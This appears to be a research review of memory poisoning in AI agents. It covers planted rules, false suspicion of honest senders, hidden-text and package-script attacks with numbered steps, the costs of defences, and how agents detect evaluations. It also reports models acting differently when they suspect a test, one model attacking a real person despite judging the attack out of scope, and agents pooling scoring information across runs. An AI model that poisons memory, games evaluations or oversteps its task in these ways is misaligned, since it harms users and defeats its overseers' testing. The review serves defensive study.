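The memory that could carry a warning about an attack into later sessions can also carry the attacker's rule, and the same hostile document can produce either one. In Leong's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 kept the attacker's address in 1, 2 and 4 of 10 runs, respectively, and every one of those entries was a security warning. GPT-5.4 read the same document and stored a plain instruction to forward mail in all 40 of its first runs.

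The agent's later actions also correlated with what it had written in memory. In the follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol and Haiku 4.5, the agent leaked the message in 11 of the 17 runs where memory held a plain instruction, and in none of the 23 runs where memory held a warning, a note to verify the rule first, or no mention of the address. The agent may have been more careful throughout those 23 runs, so this doesn't prove that the wording protected it. Han's experiments changed only the outcome in a hand-written record, so they are better evidence that the content of memory can drive the later choice, though they used a different model.

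An attacker might also plant a false note in the assistant's memory that marks the accountant as a fraud, and the assistant might then refuse the accountant's honest request. This is an inference, because researchers did not plant a false warning about an honest sender and count the resulting refusals in any of these studies.

It seems possible to get the agent to store, recall and act on a warning. The warning can look like an ordinary fact, and Hermes readily stored entries of that kind. It would name the accountant, so a request that mentions the accountant would probably bring it up. The model may then act on it because refusing or asking for confirmation looks like safe, good behavior.

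Two related results support the idea. In tests by Choi and colleagues, an attacker made the guard refuse more legitimate requests by writing directly into its memory, though that attacker had far more access than someone who can only send letters. Wang and colleagues tested rules that harm third parties, for example by changing the score in a review. Agents that had kept a rule of this general kind followed it 80% of the time in OpenClaw and 64% in Claude Code, though these rules changed a value in a document and did not make the agent refuse anyone.

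The attack is likely to fail in some firms. Dana has told the assistant to help the accountant, and her instruction should outweigh a note from an unknown source. The assistant may also remember months of routine work for the accountant. In Han's tests, a remembered refusal and a remembered success roughly cancelled each other out. If the assistant asks before refusing, Dana can also correct the note.

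Red-teamers could easily miss suspicion planted in the agent's memory, because the damage would show up only when the agent handled requests from the honest senders the attacker had named.

### What defences cost at each hurdle

Das and colleagues compared defences at all three hurdles and measured how each affected ordinary work. The table gives their results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with searchable pieces of past conversations as its memory, after 100 harmless sessions. Usefulness is the average success rate over seven kinds of ordinary task.

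| Defence | Hurdle | Attack success | Usefulness | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85% | 99% | – |
| Store only the user's own messages | Writing | 5% | 89% | The assistant forgets its own earlier suggestions |
| Store nothing from a session that reads email | Writing | 5% | 71% | It forgets whatever it learned in those sessions |
| Cut each entry to 80 characters | Retrieving | 30% | 89% | Longer facts lose their meaning |
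| Block sending after any contact with untrusted text | Acting | 0% | 71% | It can't read a message and then reply |

The averages don't show that some tasks fail completely. Blocking all sending after the assistant has read an email has no effect on many tasks, but it would stop Dana's assistant from answering mail, which is half its job.

That last defence comes with a proof that it stops the attack. The software marks a session as tainted once the agent reads outside content or retrieves a tainted memory. It then taints everything the agent writes in that session and blocks all sending from it. The attack requires the agent to retrieve the hostile entry and then send a message. The agent wrote that entry after reading the attacker's email, so the entry is tainted. Retrieving it taints the new session, and the software blocks the message. The proof assumes that the software never loses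 track of a taint label. It covers only sending, so a poisoned memory could still put a wrong account number in a summary that Dana reads and acts on herself.

Instructions to the model are easier to implement but less dependable. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated method to refine instructions against storing memories from outside content. Every model then saved almost no false preferences but still saved what users directly asked it to save. When the researchers adapted the attack to the new instructions, the rate of saving false preferences rose from 6% to 65% in Kimi K2.6 and from 1% to 15% in GPT-5.5. It stayed at zero in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers tested usefulness only with direct requests to save something, so the instructions may still have stopped the models from saving useful facts from documents.

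Filters have a different weakness, since poisoned text can look routine. Dash and colleagues tried four detectors built for prompt injection. The best one caught 68% of hostile inputs but only 43% of those with no obvious instruction, and it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. Retraining did not improve this detector. If one input in a thousand were hostile, only about 6% of its alarms would be correct.

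A stronger model may filter documents better. In Leong's tests, small models that screened retrieved documents never flagged the false policy, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged it in all 50 trials and raised no false alarms. All of those trials used one hostile document and ten harmless ones, so the same models might do worse on other material. Running a large model over every document also takes time and money.

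Leong also ran six defences on nine open models, and none stopped the write to memory. Two filters missed the hostile document because they examined only the user's request. Two others screened the retrieved documents but let it through. Extra security rules in the system prompt made no difference in the seven models whose undefended results Leong could reproduce. The only defence that worked was removing the tool that reads stored facts, which cut the attack success rate in those seven models from nearly 100% to zero.

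However, the hostile rule was still in memory. Without the tool, some models tested separately searched the firm's documents again, found the original false policy and followed it. One did so in 39 of 40 runs. Cleaning the memory is therefore not enough if the agent can still find the source. It is also unclear how much removing the tool would disrupt ordinary work, because Leong did not test tasks that need remembered facts. One model stopped attempting the user's email altogether when it was under attack and couldn't read its memory.

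Telling the agent to distrust its memory had mixed results. Leong put the label "not validated" before the recalled rule, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini still obeyed the rule every time. A system prompt that banned acting on remembered email rules stopped GPT-5.1 from obeying in all 50 runs, but never stopped GPT-4.1-mini. Han had more success with a short statement that past records don't count as permission, but used different models and a different kind of attack. A full ban would also make the assistant ignore Dana's own standing wishes about who gets invoices.

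Developers can combine defences that act at different stages. Torres and colleagues paired a stricter policy on saving memories with a screen that checks each memory on retrieval. They report that the combination sharply reduced attacks and interfered little with ordinary work.

Most of the defences at the first hurdle would also keep an agent from learning to be suspicious. If the assistant stores nothing from sessions in which it reads email, it can't record the attack either, which is also the drawback of the similar setting in Codex. If it stores only Dana's own messages, it keeps a warning only if she notices the attack and mentions it. The policy with the proof lets the assistant write the warning, but the software marks it as tainted because it comes from a session in which the assistant read hostile mail. Each time the assistant looked up the warning, it would be unable to send anything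 for the rest of that session.

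## What do real attacks on agents with memory look like?

Most of the attacks that researchers have found in use take little effort and target many people's agents at once. An attacker publishes a link, an add-on or a web page and waits for agents to come across it. The letters to Dana's firm are different because the same attacker returns to one agent day after day.

Evidence about real attacks comes in three grades. Attacks in use are those that researchers found already aimed at the public. Demonstrations are attacks that researchers carry out themselves on real software. Constructed scenarios are invented stories about what could happen, like Dana's. One account can mix grades. For example, Microsoft (2026) describes a finance chief whose assistant recommends a cloud supplier because of a link clicked weeks earlier. The supplier is fictitious, but companies do use links of that kind.

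### Links that plant a recommendation

Some company websites have "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the reader's AI assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, including health and finance businesses. Every case involved a real business trying to promote itself. Free tools generate the buttons, so a company needs no technical skill to add one.

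This is the clearest evidence of memory poisoning in use, but it covers only attempts. Microsoft does not report how many clicks there were or how many assistants saved the instruction. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some earlier attacks no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot.

The instruction also arrives as if the user had typed it. In tests by Das and colleagues, storing only the user's own messages stopped most attacks, but that defence probably wouldn't stop this one. A tester who hid instructions only in documents and emails would never try this attack.

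Users can find the planted entry by looking through their saved memories. However, nothing marks it as an attack, and the assistant would later treat it as one of the user's preferences.

### Malicious add-ons

Hermes Agent writes its own skills, which are packages of instructions and code, but users can also install skills that strangers have published. OpenClaw's marketplace for skills is called ClawHub. In its ToxicSkills audit, the security company Snyk (2026) scanned 3,984 published skills and confirmed by hand that 76 were malicious. These 76 skills stole passwords and keys, installed back doors or sent out private data. The audit's headline reports 1,467 "malicious payloads", but that is the number of skills with any security flaw, including careless handling of keys.

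An installed skill has the agent's permissions, so it can edit the agent's memory files. Snyk tells users to check two of them, SOUL.md and MEMORY.md, but doesn't say how many of the 76 skills changed them. Snyk separately reports a campaign on 27–29 January 2026 in which attackers targeted those files using 335 skills that shared one control server. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) lists planting instructions in an agent's memory among five techniques that the malware-scanning service was seeing in skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing detectors, describes a skill with a script that rewrites the agent's prompt.

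Attackers are therefore trying to alter agents' memory through skills, but these accounts don't show how many agents the attackers changed or how those agents behaved afterwards. The best exposure figure is for one fake ClawHub tool, which had nearly 100 installations when Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reported it. Snyk doesn't assume that every malicious skill led to a successful attack.

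A user may learn of the attack when the marketplace removes the skill, but by then the skill may have corrupted the agent's memory. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that uninstalling a skill doesn't undo its changes to instruction files, and that the agent can't tell entries the skill added from ones the user wrote.

### Hidden text on web pages

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has collected prompt injections from live websites. Its *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) describes injections meant to make an agent send the attacker $5,000, buy a subscription or delete a database. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make the agent produce irrelevant output. One scam page contained an injection meant to get an automated ad reviewer to approve the page, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed reviewer. Forcepoint's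 *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* adds ten verified examples, including attempts at fraud and key theft.

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for prompt injections and found mostly pranks, promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. The few injections meant to steal data were crude, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had already published.

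*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) has the largest count, with 15,387 confirmed injections from Common Crawl and two other sources. Only 13 were attempts to extract secrets or system instructions. 4,093 were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material from AI systems, and 3,096 were meant to identify automated visitors. Most of the 15,387 were aimed at crawlers and scrapers, which collect pages in bulk, rather than at personal assistants.

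Neither Unit 42 nor Khodayari and colleagues list planting a memory as a separate aim of attacks. The attack text could still end up in memory if an agent saves a summary of everything it read.

Some attempts to identify visitors ask any AI reading the page to include a certain phrase in its reply, and others lure it into contacting an address that reveals it is an AI. An agent in ordinary use can therefore be right that a page is testing it, even with no red team involved. Attackers also present their instructions as tests. One page in Unit 42's collection described buying running shoes as part of a product test, and told the agent that the test would fail unless it acted at once. An agent that recorded that page as a test would have believed the attacker's cover story.

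### Two demonstrations on real software

Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much*, from October 2025, demonstrates memory poisoning on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. The researchers built a travel chatbot, switched on its memory and took the part of both attacker and victim:

1. The attacker sends the victim a link to a page about national parks, with instructions hidden below the visible text.
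2. The victim asks the chatbot to read the page, and it gives a normal answer.
3. When the session ends, a model summarises the conversation for memory. The hidden text imitates the layout of the summariser's own prompt, so the model copies the attacker's instructions into the summary.
4. The software loads that summary into later sessions, and the chatbot silently sends the user's conversation history to the attacker.

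The attack required only one visit to one page, and the victim saw nothing wrong. Developers can set this kind of memory to last up to 365 days. The researchers used Amazon's default prompts but left its optional filter, Bedrock Guardrails, switched off. Amazon replied that turning on the filter's prompt-attack policy protects effectively.

Cisco attacked Claude Code's memory through a software package. The user asked the agent to set up a project, and the agent offered to install the packages the project needed. Once the user approved, a script in one package overwrote the memory notes of every project on the computer. The script also changed a setting so that the attacker's text was added to every prompt, and it made sure memory would switch back on if the user had disabled it. When the researchers later asked where to store a secret key, the agent recommended putting it in a shared source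 file, without a security warning.

In this attack, ordinary code wrote to the files, so the attacker didn't have to persuade a model to save anything. Even if the agent had learned to be careful about what it stores, that caution wouldn't have helped. The agent might have refused the installation, but installing packages is a routine part of setting up a project.

Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 of Claude Code by removing user memories from the system prompt, the instructions that carry the most authority with the model. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a Cisco researcher calls this the right fix and says it reduces the particular high-trust route the team had found. The change doesn't stop a script from editing the files. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the computer's user and any script running as that user, and that users are responsible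 for checking the packages they install.

A single poisoned memory may also spread to other users and to the helper agents that a main agent starts, according to Help Net Security's interview with Cisco's Idan Habler, *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026).

Both demonstrations show that the attack can work on real software, but neither includes a success rate or evidence that criminals have used the method.

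### One attempt on many agents, or many attempts on one

An attacker can make one attempt on each of many agents (a broad campaign) or many attempts on one agent (a repeated campaign). The thief in Dana's example runs a repeated campaign, but the attacks found in use fit the broad pattern much better, as the table shows.

| | Recommendation links | Malicious skills | Web page injections |
|---|---|---|---|
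| Target | Anyone who clicks | Anyone who installs the skill | Any AI system that reads the page |
| Attempts on one agent | Not counted | Not counted | One on 75.8% of Unit 42's pages, up to 24 on a single page |
| Period | Found over 60 days | Three days of uploads in one campaign | Often more than a year on the same page |
| Variety | 50 prompts with much the same wording | Many copies from a few campaigns | 54 templates cover 95% of cases |
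| Sign of an attack | An entry in the list of saved memories | Perhaps a removal notice or a scanner's warning | Some models flag the text |
| Attacker's gain | Promotion, with no measured effect | Keys and passwords, with no count of losses | Disruption, promotion or money, with few confirmed results |

The skills are less varied than their number suggests. *Technical Report* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), which gives the full method of Snyk's audit, traces more than 40 skills with the same pattern to one party that generated them automatically. The audit counted such copies separately when they had different names or authors. *MalSkillBench* reaches a similar conclusion from 703 malicious skills found on ClawHub. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* describes another campaign that mass-uploaded malicious skills disguised as ordinary plug-ins.

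These studies don't show that repeated campaigns are rare, because none of them followed one agent over time. Microsoft looked at links, Snyk at published packages, and the web researchers at pages. If a thief wrote to Dana's firm every morning for a month, those methods would probably miss the pattern.

The page with 24 injections comes closest to a repeated campaign. It contained the same demand for approval hidden in many different ways, apparently so that at least one would get past the filters. But an agent would read them all in a single visit, so the attacker could not revise the text after a failure.

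Agents can also meet the same attack repeatedly because nobody removes it. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on pages in October 2025, then looked up older copies of those pages. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection. An assistant that checked one of these pages every week could have read the same hidden sentence about 50 times without the attacker adapting it.

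In a broad campaign, an agent may never meet the same attacker again, so its own memory of the attack may help little. A warning shared among many agents could help more, because attackers reuse much of their wording. In a repeated campaign, a single agent's memory matters far more, and the attacker may also learn from each failure.

In either pattern, the agent is rarely told clearly that an attack has succeeded. The defence built by Le and colleagues relied on a verdict of harm, which Dana's assistant would lack unless Dana noticed the leaked invoices or the firm ran a similar check.

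### How common attacks are

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web pages from Common Crawl and found injections on 9,676 of them, or about eight per million. The affected pages were on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, which are roughly equivalent to websites. An agent that opened 100 of the searched pages at random every day would meet an injection about once every three and a half years.

At that frequency, an agent with the invented refusal rates used earlier, 90% for attacks and 5% for harmless content, would be correct in only about one of every 6,900 refusals, and even that one might involve a prank or a copyright notice.

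The estimate is a lower bound. The researchers searched for known phrases, so they would have missed unfamiliar or disguised wording and many injections in other languages. The archive leaves out most pages behind a login and would miss hostile text that a site shows only to AI agents. How often agents encounter injections also depends on which sites they visit. Injections were less common on the most popular sites and more common on some kinds of site, such as job listings.

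The count also comes from a single archive, made in October 2025. Google found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it doesn't give the totals needed to calculate a rate.

Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious differ by a factor of more than 100. Snyk's 76 confirmed cases are 1.9% of the skills it scanned. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed that 157 of the 98,380 skills it processed were malicious, or 0.16%. *SkillGate* (2026) cites a count of 1,184 malicious packages in the ClawHavoc campaign, roughly 20% of the skills then listed on ClawHub. The studies covered different collections and used different methods, and one automated uploader can change the share within days. These estimates count published skills, so malicious skills' share of installations could be much lower if people mostly choose well-known skills,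 or higher if attackers promote theirs well.

Neither Microsoft nor Unit 42 reports what share of messages contain a prompt injection for email, the route into Dana's firm. The share can't be calculated from Microsoft's 50 prompts, because Microsoft doesn't report how many emails or links it examined.

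## Can memory tell an agent that it is being tested?

An agent can probably tell from its memory that it is being tested, but there appears to be no study that varies an agent's persistent memory and also measures its test awareness. When Opus 4.7 rejected the credit card rule in the tests by Gadgil and colleagues, it called the text an injection and did not mention a test. Learned suspicion may therefore involve no belief about testers, although Gadgil and colleagues warn that a model may make up its explanation afterwards.

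### How researchers measure test awareness

The simplest method is to count how often a model mentions a test while it works. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports using this method at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers put models in simulated scenarios as research assistants at an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. Another language model scanned the transcripts for mentions of testing, and people reviewed those it flagged. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases when it answered directly and 17.1% when it reasoned in writing first. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 26.5% and 36.3%.

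These rates include passing remarks, and the models often still did the task as if it were real. The method can also miss awareness. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning.

The simulator could rewind a conversation when the model became suspicious and try a different approach. This works because the model remembers nothing from the abandoned attempt. An agent that had saved its suspicion in a memory file would find the note on the next attempt, unless the testers rewound the file too.

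Researchers can also ask the model directly. Souly and colleagues either showed it two transcripts and asked which came from an evaluation, or asked it after a task whether the task had been an evaluation. They used real sessions of AISI staff working with Claude Code for comparison. When the simulator imitated those everyday tasks, even the best model picked the right transcript only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise, largely because the tasks were unusually sensitive.

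So an unusual task can suggest a test even when the environment is realistic. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports something similar for models with downloadable weights, whose awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible and not on how realistic the scenario was. The inbox Dana's assistant works in might look real, but the number of suppliers asking for copies of invoices could still suggest a test.

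Counting a model's unprompted mentions of a test and asking it directly can rank models in opposite orders. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's results for two successive Claude models. Opus 4.5 mentioned a test unprompted in 11.0% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 2.3%. But when AISI asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified the test in 12.5% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 45.5%. A count of mentions is therefore a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test. Asking can overcount, because the question itself raises the possibility of a test, and a correct answer doesn't show that the model had thought of one during the task.

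A third method looks inside the model. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a linear probe, which is a direction in the model's internal activations, from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair was of the kind "You are talking to a real user" and the other of the kind "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The probe is the average difference between them, and a new prompt's score is how far its activation lies along that direction:

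$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(a(x_i^{+}) - a(x_i^{-})\right), \qquad s(x) = \frac{a(x)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation at the last token of prompt $x$, $x_i^{+}$ is the real-user prompt, and $x_i^{-}$ is the evaluator prompt. A higher score means the prompt looks more like ordinary use.

In all six models tested, the probe at the best layer separated real chats from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a random chat a higher score than a random benchmark question, so guessing would give 0.5. But the scores hardly predicted whether the models wrote that they were being tested. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness. The models may have recognised the tests without mentioning it, or the probe may have detected the style of benchmark questions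 without the model concluding anything from it.

To check such methods, researchers need to know whether the model recognised a particular prompt as a test. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B to reveal this, using about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training removed most mentions of tests from the model's reasoning. When its system prompt identified it as one of these models, it added the sign to 99.7% of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and to 14.8% of answers in ordinary chats.

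Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict from the model's activations whether it was about to add the sign. Across four benchmarks, the best probe had a median AUROC of 0.66. The Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into words, reached 0.72, and an Activation Oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, reached 0.63. On one benchmark, all three were close to chance. The trained model adds the sign mainly in response to exam-like questions, and it never did so on AgentHarm, an agent benchmark whose tasks involve tools.

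The remaining method, steering, changes a model's activations while it runs. When Heidari and colleagues steered four of the models towards the evaluator side of the probe, their stated awareness rose by roughly 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Steering is more useful for testing the effects of awareness than for measuring its level.

### Does awareness change behavior?

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which Anthropic used steering to suppress features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that respond to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, which suggests that it had been behaving well partly because it thought it was being evaluated.

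But steering might also weaken a model's safety directly. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) identified the 5,000 neurons whose activity differed most when a model was writing about a test, and held them at their usual values for other times. Mentions of tests almost disappeared. In QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests also fell, even in runs where the model had said nothing about a test. The loss of written mentions accounted for only 4–10% of the fall. About half came from disrupting the neurons' own contribution to refusal. When the researchers preserved that contribution, refusals partly recovered while mentions of tests stayed rare. A change in unstated awareness could explain some of the rest.

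A model's compliance also depends on which kind of test its reasoning mentions. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, compared two kinds of remarks about tests in Qwen3-32B's reasoning. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it described the user as testing whether it could follow instructions than when it described the user as testing its boundaries. They then inserted both kinds of remarks into reasoning that had not mentioned a test, and 10 of the 11 insertions moved compliance in the expected direction. Dana's assistant may therefore become easier to attack if its memory contains "someone is checking how well I handle requests", and more careful if it contains "someone is checking whether I leak invoices".

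Other results are mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. This is a correlation, and more obvious hazards may have prompted both the suspicion and the caution. In one episode the model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct, but it poured anyway because it decided that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done". Donnelly and colleagues also cite two experiments that added or removed reasoning about tests. This changed how often models acted covertly in the experiment by Schoen and others, but had at most small effects on the answers of open models in the one by Knecht and others.

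Models can also behave differently in tests than in real use without mentioning a test. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied coding models trained to use type hints (labels for kinds of data) more often in tests. After the researchers removed every mention of testing they could detect, a gap of 7.0 percentage points remained in one model and 65.3 in another. *measuring non verbalised eval awareness* found that similar models normally stated nearly all of their awareness, but that much of it could go unstated when they had to answer without reasoning. Because these models were trained to act differently in tests, the results show that unstated awareness is possible, but not how common it is.

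If models can recognise tests, it is hard to judge whether newer ones are safer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often they tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

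Together, these results make it likely that test awareness changes behavior in some models. They don't establish how large the change is in general, or even its direction.

### Notes about a test

The most direct way an agent could learn from memory that it is being tested is by reading a note it wrote itself. Some developers ask for such notes. *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026) describes an agent that ends each session by recording which strategy "worked best for this benchmark", and a later session can start from that file. The agent is told not to copy expected answers or hidden tests into the file, but the file still shows that the task is a benchmark. The agent in that system is supposed to know this, but Dana's assistant could produce the same kind of note by accident if it saved a remark that Monday's letter looked like a security exercise.

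The agent would also have to believe the note in a later session. Donnelly and colleagues show that a short statement can have a large effect on a model trained to respond to evaluations. On HarmBench, their model added the § sign to 5.0% of answers normally and to 94.3% when told in the system prompt that it was being evaluated. Telling it that it was not being evaluated reduced the rate to below 1% on every benchmark where they tried it. But on AgentHarm, telling the model that it was being evaluated raised the rate only from zero to 6.3%. A retrieved note also carries less authority than a system prompt, so its effect might be smaller.

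The closest thing to a memory experiment comes from AISI's investigation of Mythos 5. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking exercises, the model attacked a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with the exercise. The task was so long that the software had to replace the model's full history with a summary the model had written. That summary described real people and systems with words such as "persona" and "sim", which carried forward the mistaken idea that they were simulated. The summary works much like persistent memory, although it was used within a single task.

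Järviniemi and colleagues replaced the misleading words with neutral ones, then added up to 16 details indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. They ran 25 simulations at each of nine levels, from no added details to all 16. In separate runs, they asked Mythos 5 about the situation instead of letting it continue. With about four added details, it said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every simulation, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

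The carried-over text therefore changed what the model said about its situation much more readily than it changed what the model did. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was reasoning towards whatever conclusion let it finish the task, so an agent under less pressure to finish might act on the same text. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge a memory note's effect by the agent's answers alone. For example, Dana's assistant might say that the letters are a test and still handle the invoices exactly as before.

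The note could also be wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often models doing real internal work at the company showed signs of believing they were in a simulation. If that rate applied independently to each of an agent's sessions, the agent would have about a 53% chance of making this mistake at least once in 100 sessions, and a single note could carry it into all later sessions.

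### Traces of earlier runs

An agent can also find evidence of a test without having chosen to remember that evidence. *AdaPRA* (2026) describes a system for data science tasks in which an agent makes several attempts at the same problem. The software clears the model's context between attempts but keeps the workspace, including notes, trained models and earlier submissions. It also gives the agent summaries of the previous attempts. DSGym, another system the paper describes, resets the workspace each time.

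An agent that finds three earlier submissions for the same task in a folder has some reason to suspect an evaluation. The evidence is weak, since ordinary users also retry failed tasks. Old attacks might be stronger evidence. If a red team left last month's attack letters in the firm's mail archive, Dana's assistant could find them with a search even after someone had emptied its memory. It might also find the testers' covering email there.

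Traces can also survive outside the user's computer. BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web. In 2026, Anthropic revised the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's test results, after a better detection method found more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. There were 3 such cases when one agent worked alone and 11 when several worked together. Anthropic marked the 3 as wrong, which lowered the single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%. It reran the other 11 questions with the leaked material blocked. The agents still answered 8 correctly, and the multi-agent score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

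Anthropic made a similar revision for Claude Sonnet 4.6, covering 9 single-agent and 11 multi-agent cases. When the company reran the 11 multi-agent cases without the leaks, only 5 answers were still correct. The revisions changed both models' overall scores by less than one percentage point.

These corrections show that an agent without memory can find a test's answers through an ordinary web search. They don't measure test awareness, because a model can use a leaked answer without identifying it as part of a test. Persistent memory could preserve such a discovery if the agent saved the test's name or where it found the answer.

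Agents can also share information across separate runs. In an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, agents in separate runs pooled what they had learned about their scoring, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### How many attacks the agent remembers

Even if no note or file mentions a test, the agent may notice that it has met a suspicious number of attacks. Bayes' rule shows how much it could conclude from this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before reading its memory the agent puts the chance of a test at 10%, a real campaign against the firm at 1% and ordinary use at 89%. A session has a 50% chance of containing a visible attack in a test or a campaign, and a 1% chance in ordinary use.

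If memory covers three sessions and $k$ of them contained an attack, the probability of each explanation $H$ is

$$\Pr(H \mid k) = \frac{\Pr(H)\,p_H^{\,k}\,(1-p_H)^{3-k}}{\sum_{J}\Pr(J)\,p_J^{\,k}\,(1-p_J)^{3-k}},$$

where $p_H$ is the chance of an attack in one session under that explanation, and the sum runs over all three explanations. With attacks in two of the three sessions, the numerators are:

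- Test: $0.10 \times 0.5^2 \times 0.5 = 0.0125$
- Campaign: $0.01 \times 0.5^2 \times 0.5 = 0.00125$
- Ordinary use: $0.89 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 \approx 0.000088$

Dividing each by their total gives about 90%, 9% and 0.6%. The table shows the results for other numbers of attacks.

| Sessions with an attack | Test | Real campaign | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 1.4% | 0.1% | 98.4% |
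| 1 of 3 | 55.6% | 5.6% | 38.8% |
| 2 of 3 | 90.3% | 9.0% | 0.6% |
| 3 of 3 | 90.9% | 9.1% | under 0.1% |

Two attacks rule out ordinary use almost completely. But a test is still ten times as likely as a campaign in every row, as it was before the assistant read its memory, because the attacks are equally likely under both explanations. The assistant's 90% confidence in a test comes from its starting assumption that tests are more common than campaigns. If it had started with 1% for a test and 10% for a campaign, the same two attacks would have left it 90% sure that the thief was real.

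A cue can change the ratio only if it is more common in one case than in the other. Suppose the hidden text uses a security company's address, and that this happens in 40% of tests and 2% of real campaigns or ordinary sessions. After two attacks, the probability of a test would rise to about 99.5%. Suppose instead that a customer reported losing money to someone with a copied invoice, which might happen in 30% of campaigns and 1% of the other cases. A real campaign would then become the more likely explanation, at about 75%.

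Attackers can imitate testers' cues, as with the web page that presented a purchase as part of a product test. A cue becomes weaker evidence of a test as attackers imitate it more often.

The number of attacks an agent remembers can suggest that it is being tested, if testers attack more often than criminals do. If a real campaign produced a visible attack in only 10% of sessions, two attacks in three sessions would put the probability of a test at about 99%. Red teams have a reason to fit many attacks into a short exercise, while most attacks found in real use target many agents rather than the same one repeatedly. An agent might therefore be right to treat many attacks in one week as a sign of testing, although a criminal who kept attacking the same agent would produce the same pattern.

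The calculation also depends on whether memory includes the sessions without attacks. In this example, ordinary use would produce an average of two attacks in 200 sessions. But an agent that saves attacks and discards routine work, as the defence built by Le and colleagues does with successful attacks, might retrieve only the two attacks. If it treated those as its whole history, it would put the probability of a test at about 91%. A search for "suspicious letters" could mislead Dana's assistant in the same way, even if its memory held a complete record.

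The example shows what an agent could justifiably conclude, but models may not reason this way. Researchers have not yet measured whether remembering more attacks makes a model more likely to suspect a test.

Some evidence suggests that an ordinary history can make a test harder to recognise. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through and had another model play the user from there. That model led the agent into situations that might tempt it to overstep, such as needing to edit a locked file. In 900 of these continuations, across three agents, the agent never said outright that it was in a test, and it seemed unsure in only five. One of the 100 original sessions was also flagged for possible test awareness.

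A judge model rated the continuations about as realistic as the sessions they came from, and rated scenarios built from scratch as clearly less realistic. However, the real history was in the current conversation, not in persistent memory. Lim and Neo also counted awareness only when the model stated it unprompted, and models can reveal far more when asked. If the effect carries over to stored history, months of genuine mail in memory would make a red team's first letter to Dana's firm look like ordinary mail.

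## Does a red-team exercise with memory switched on show what real attackers would achieve?

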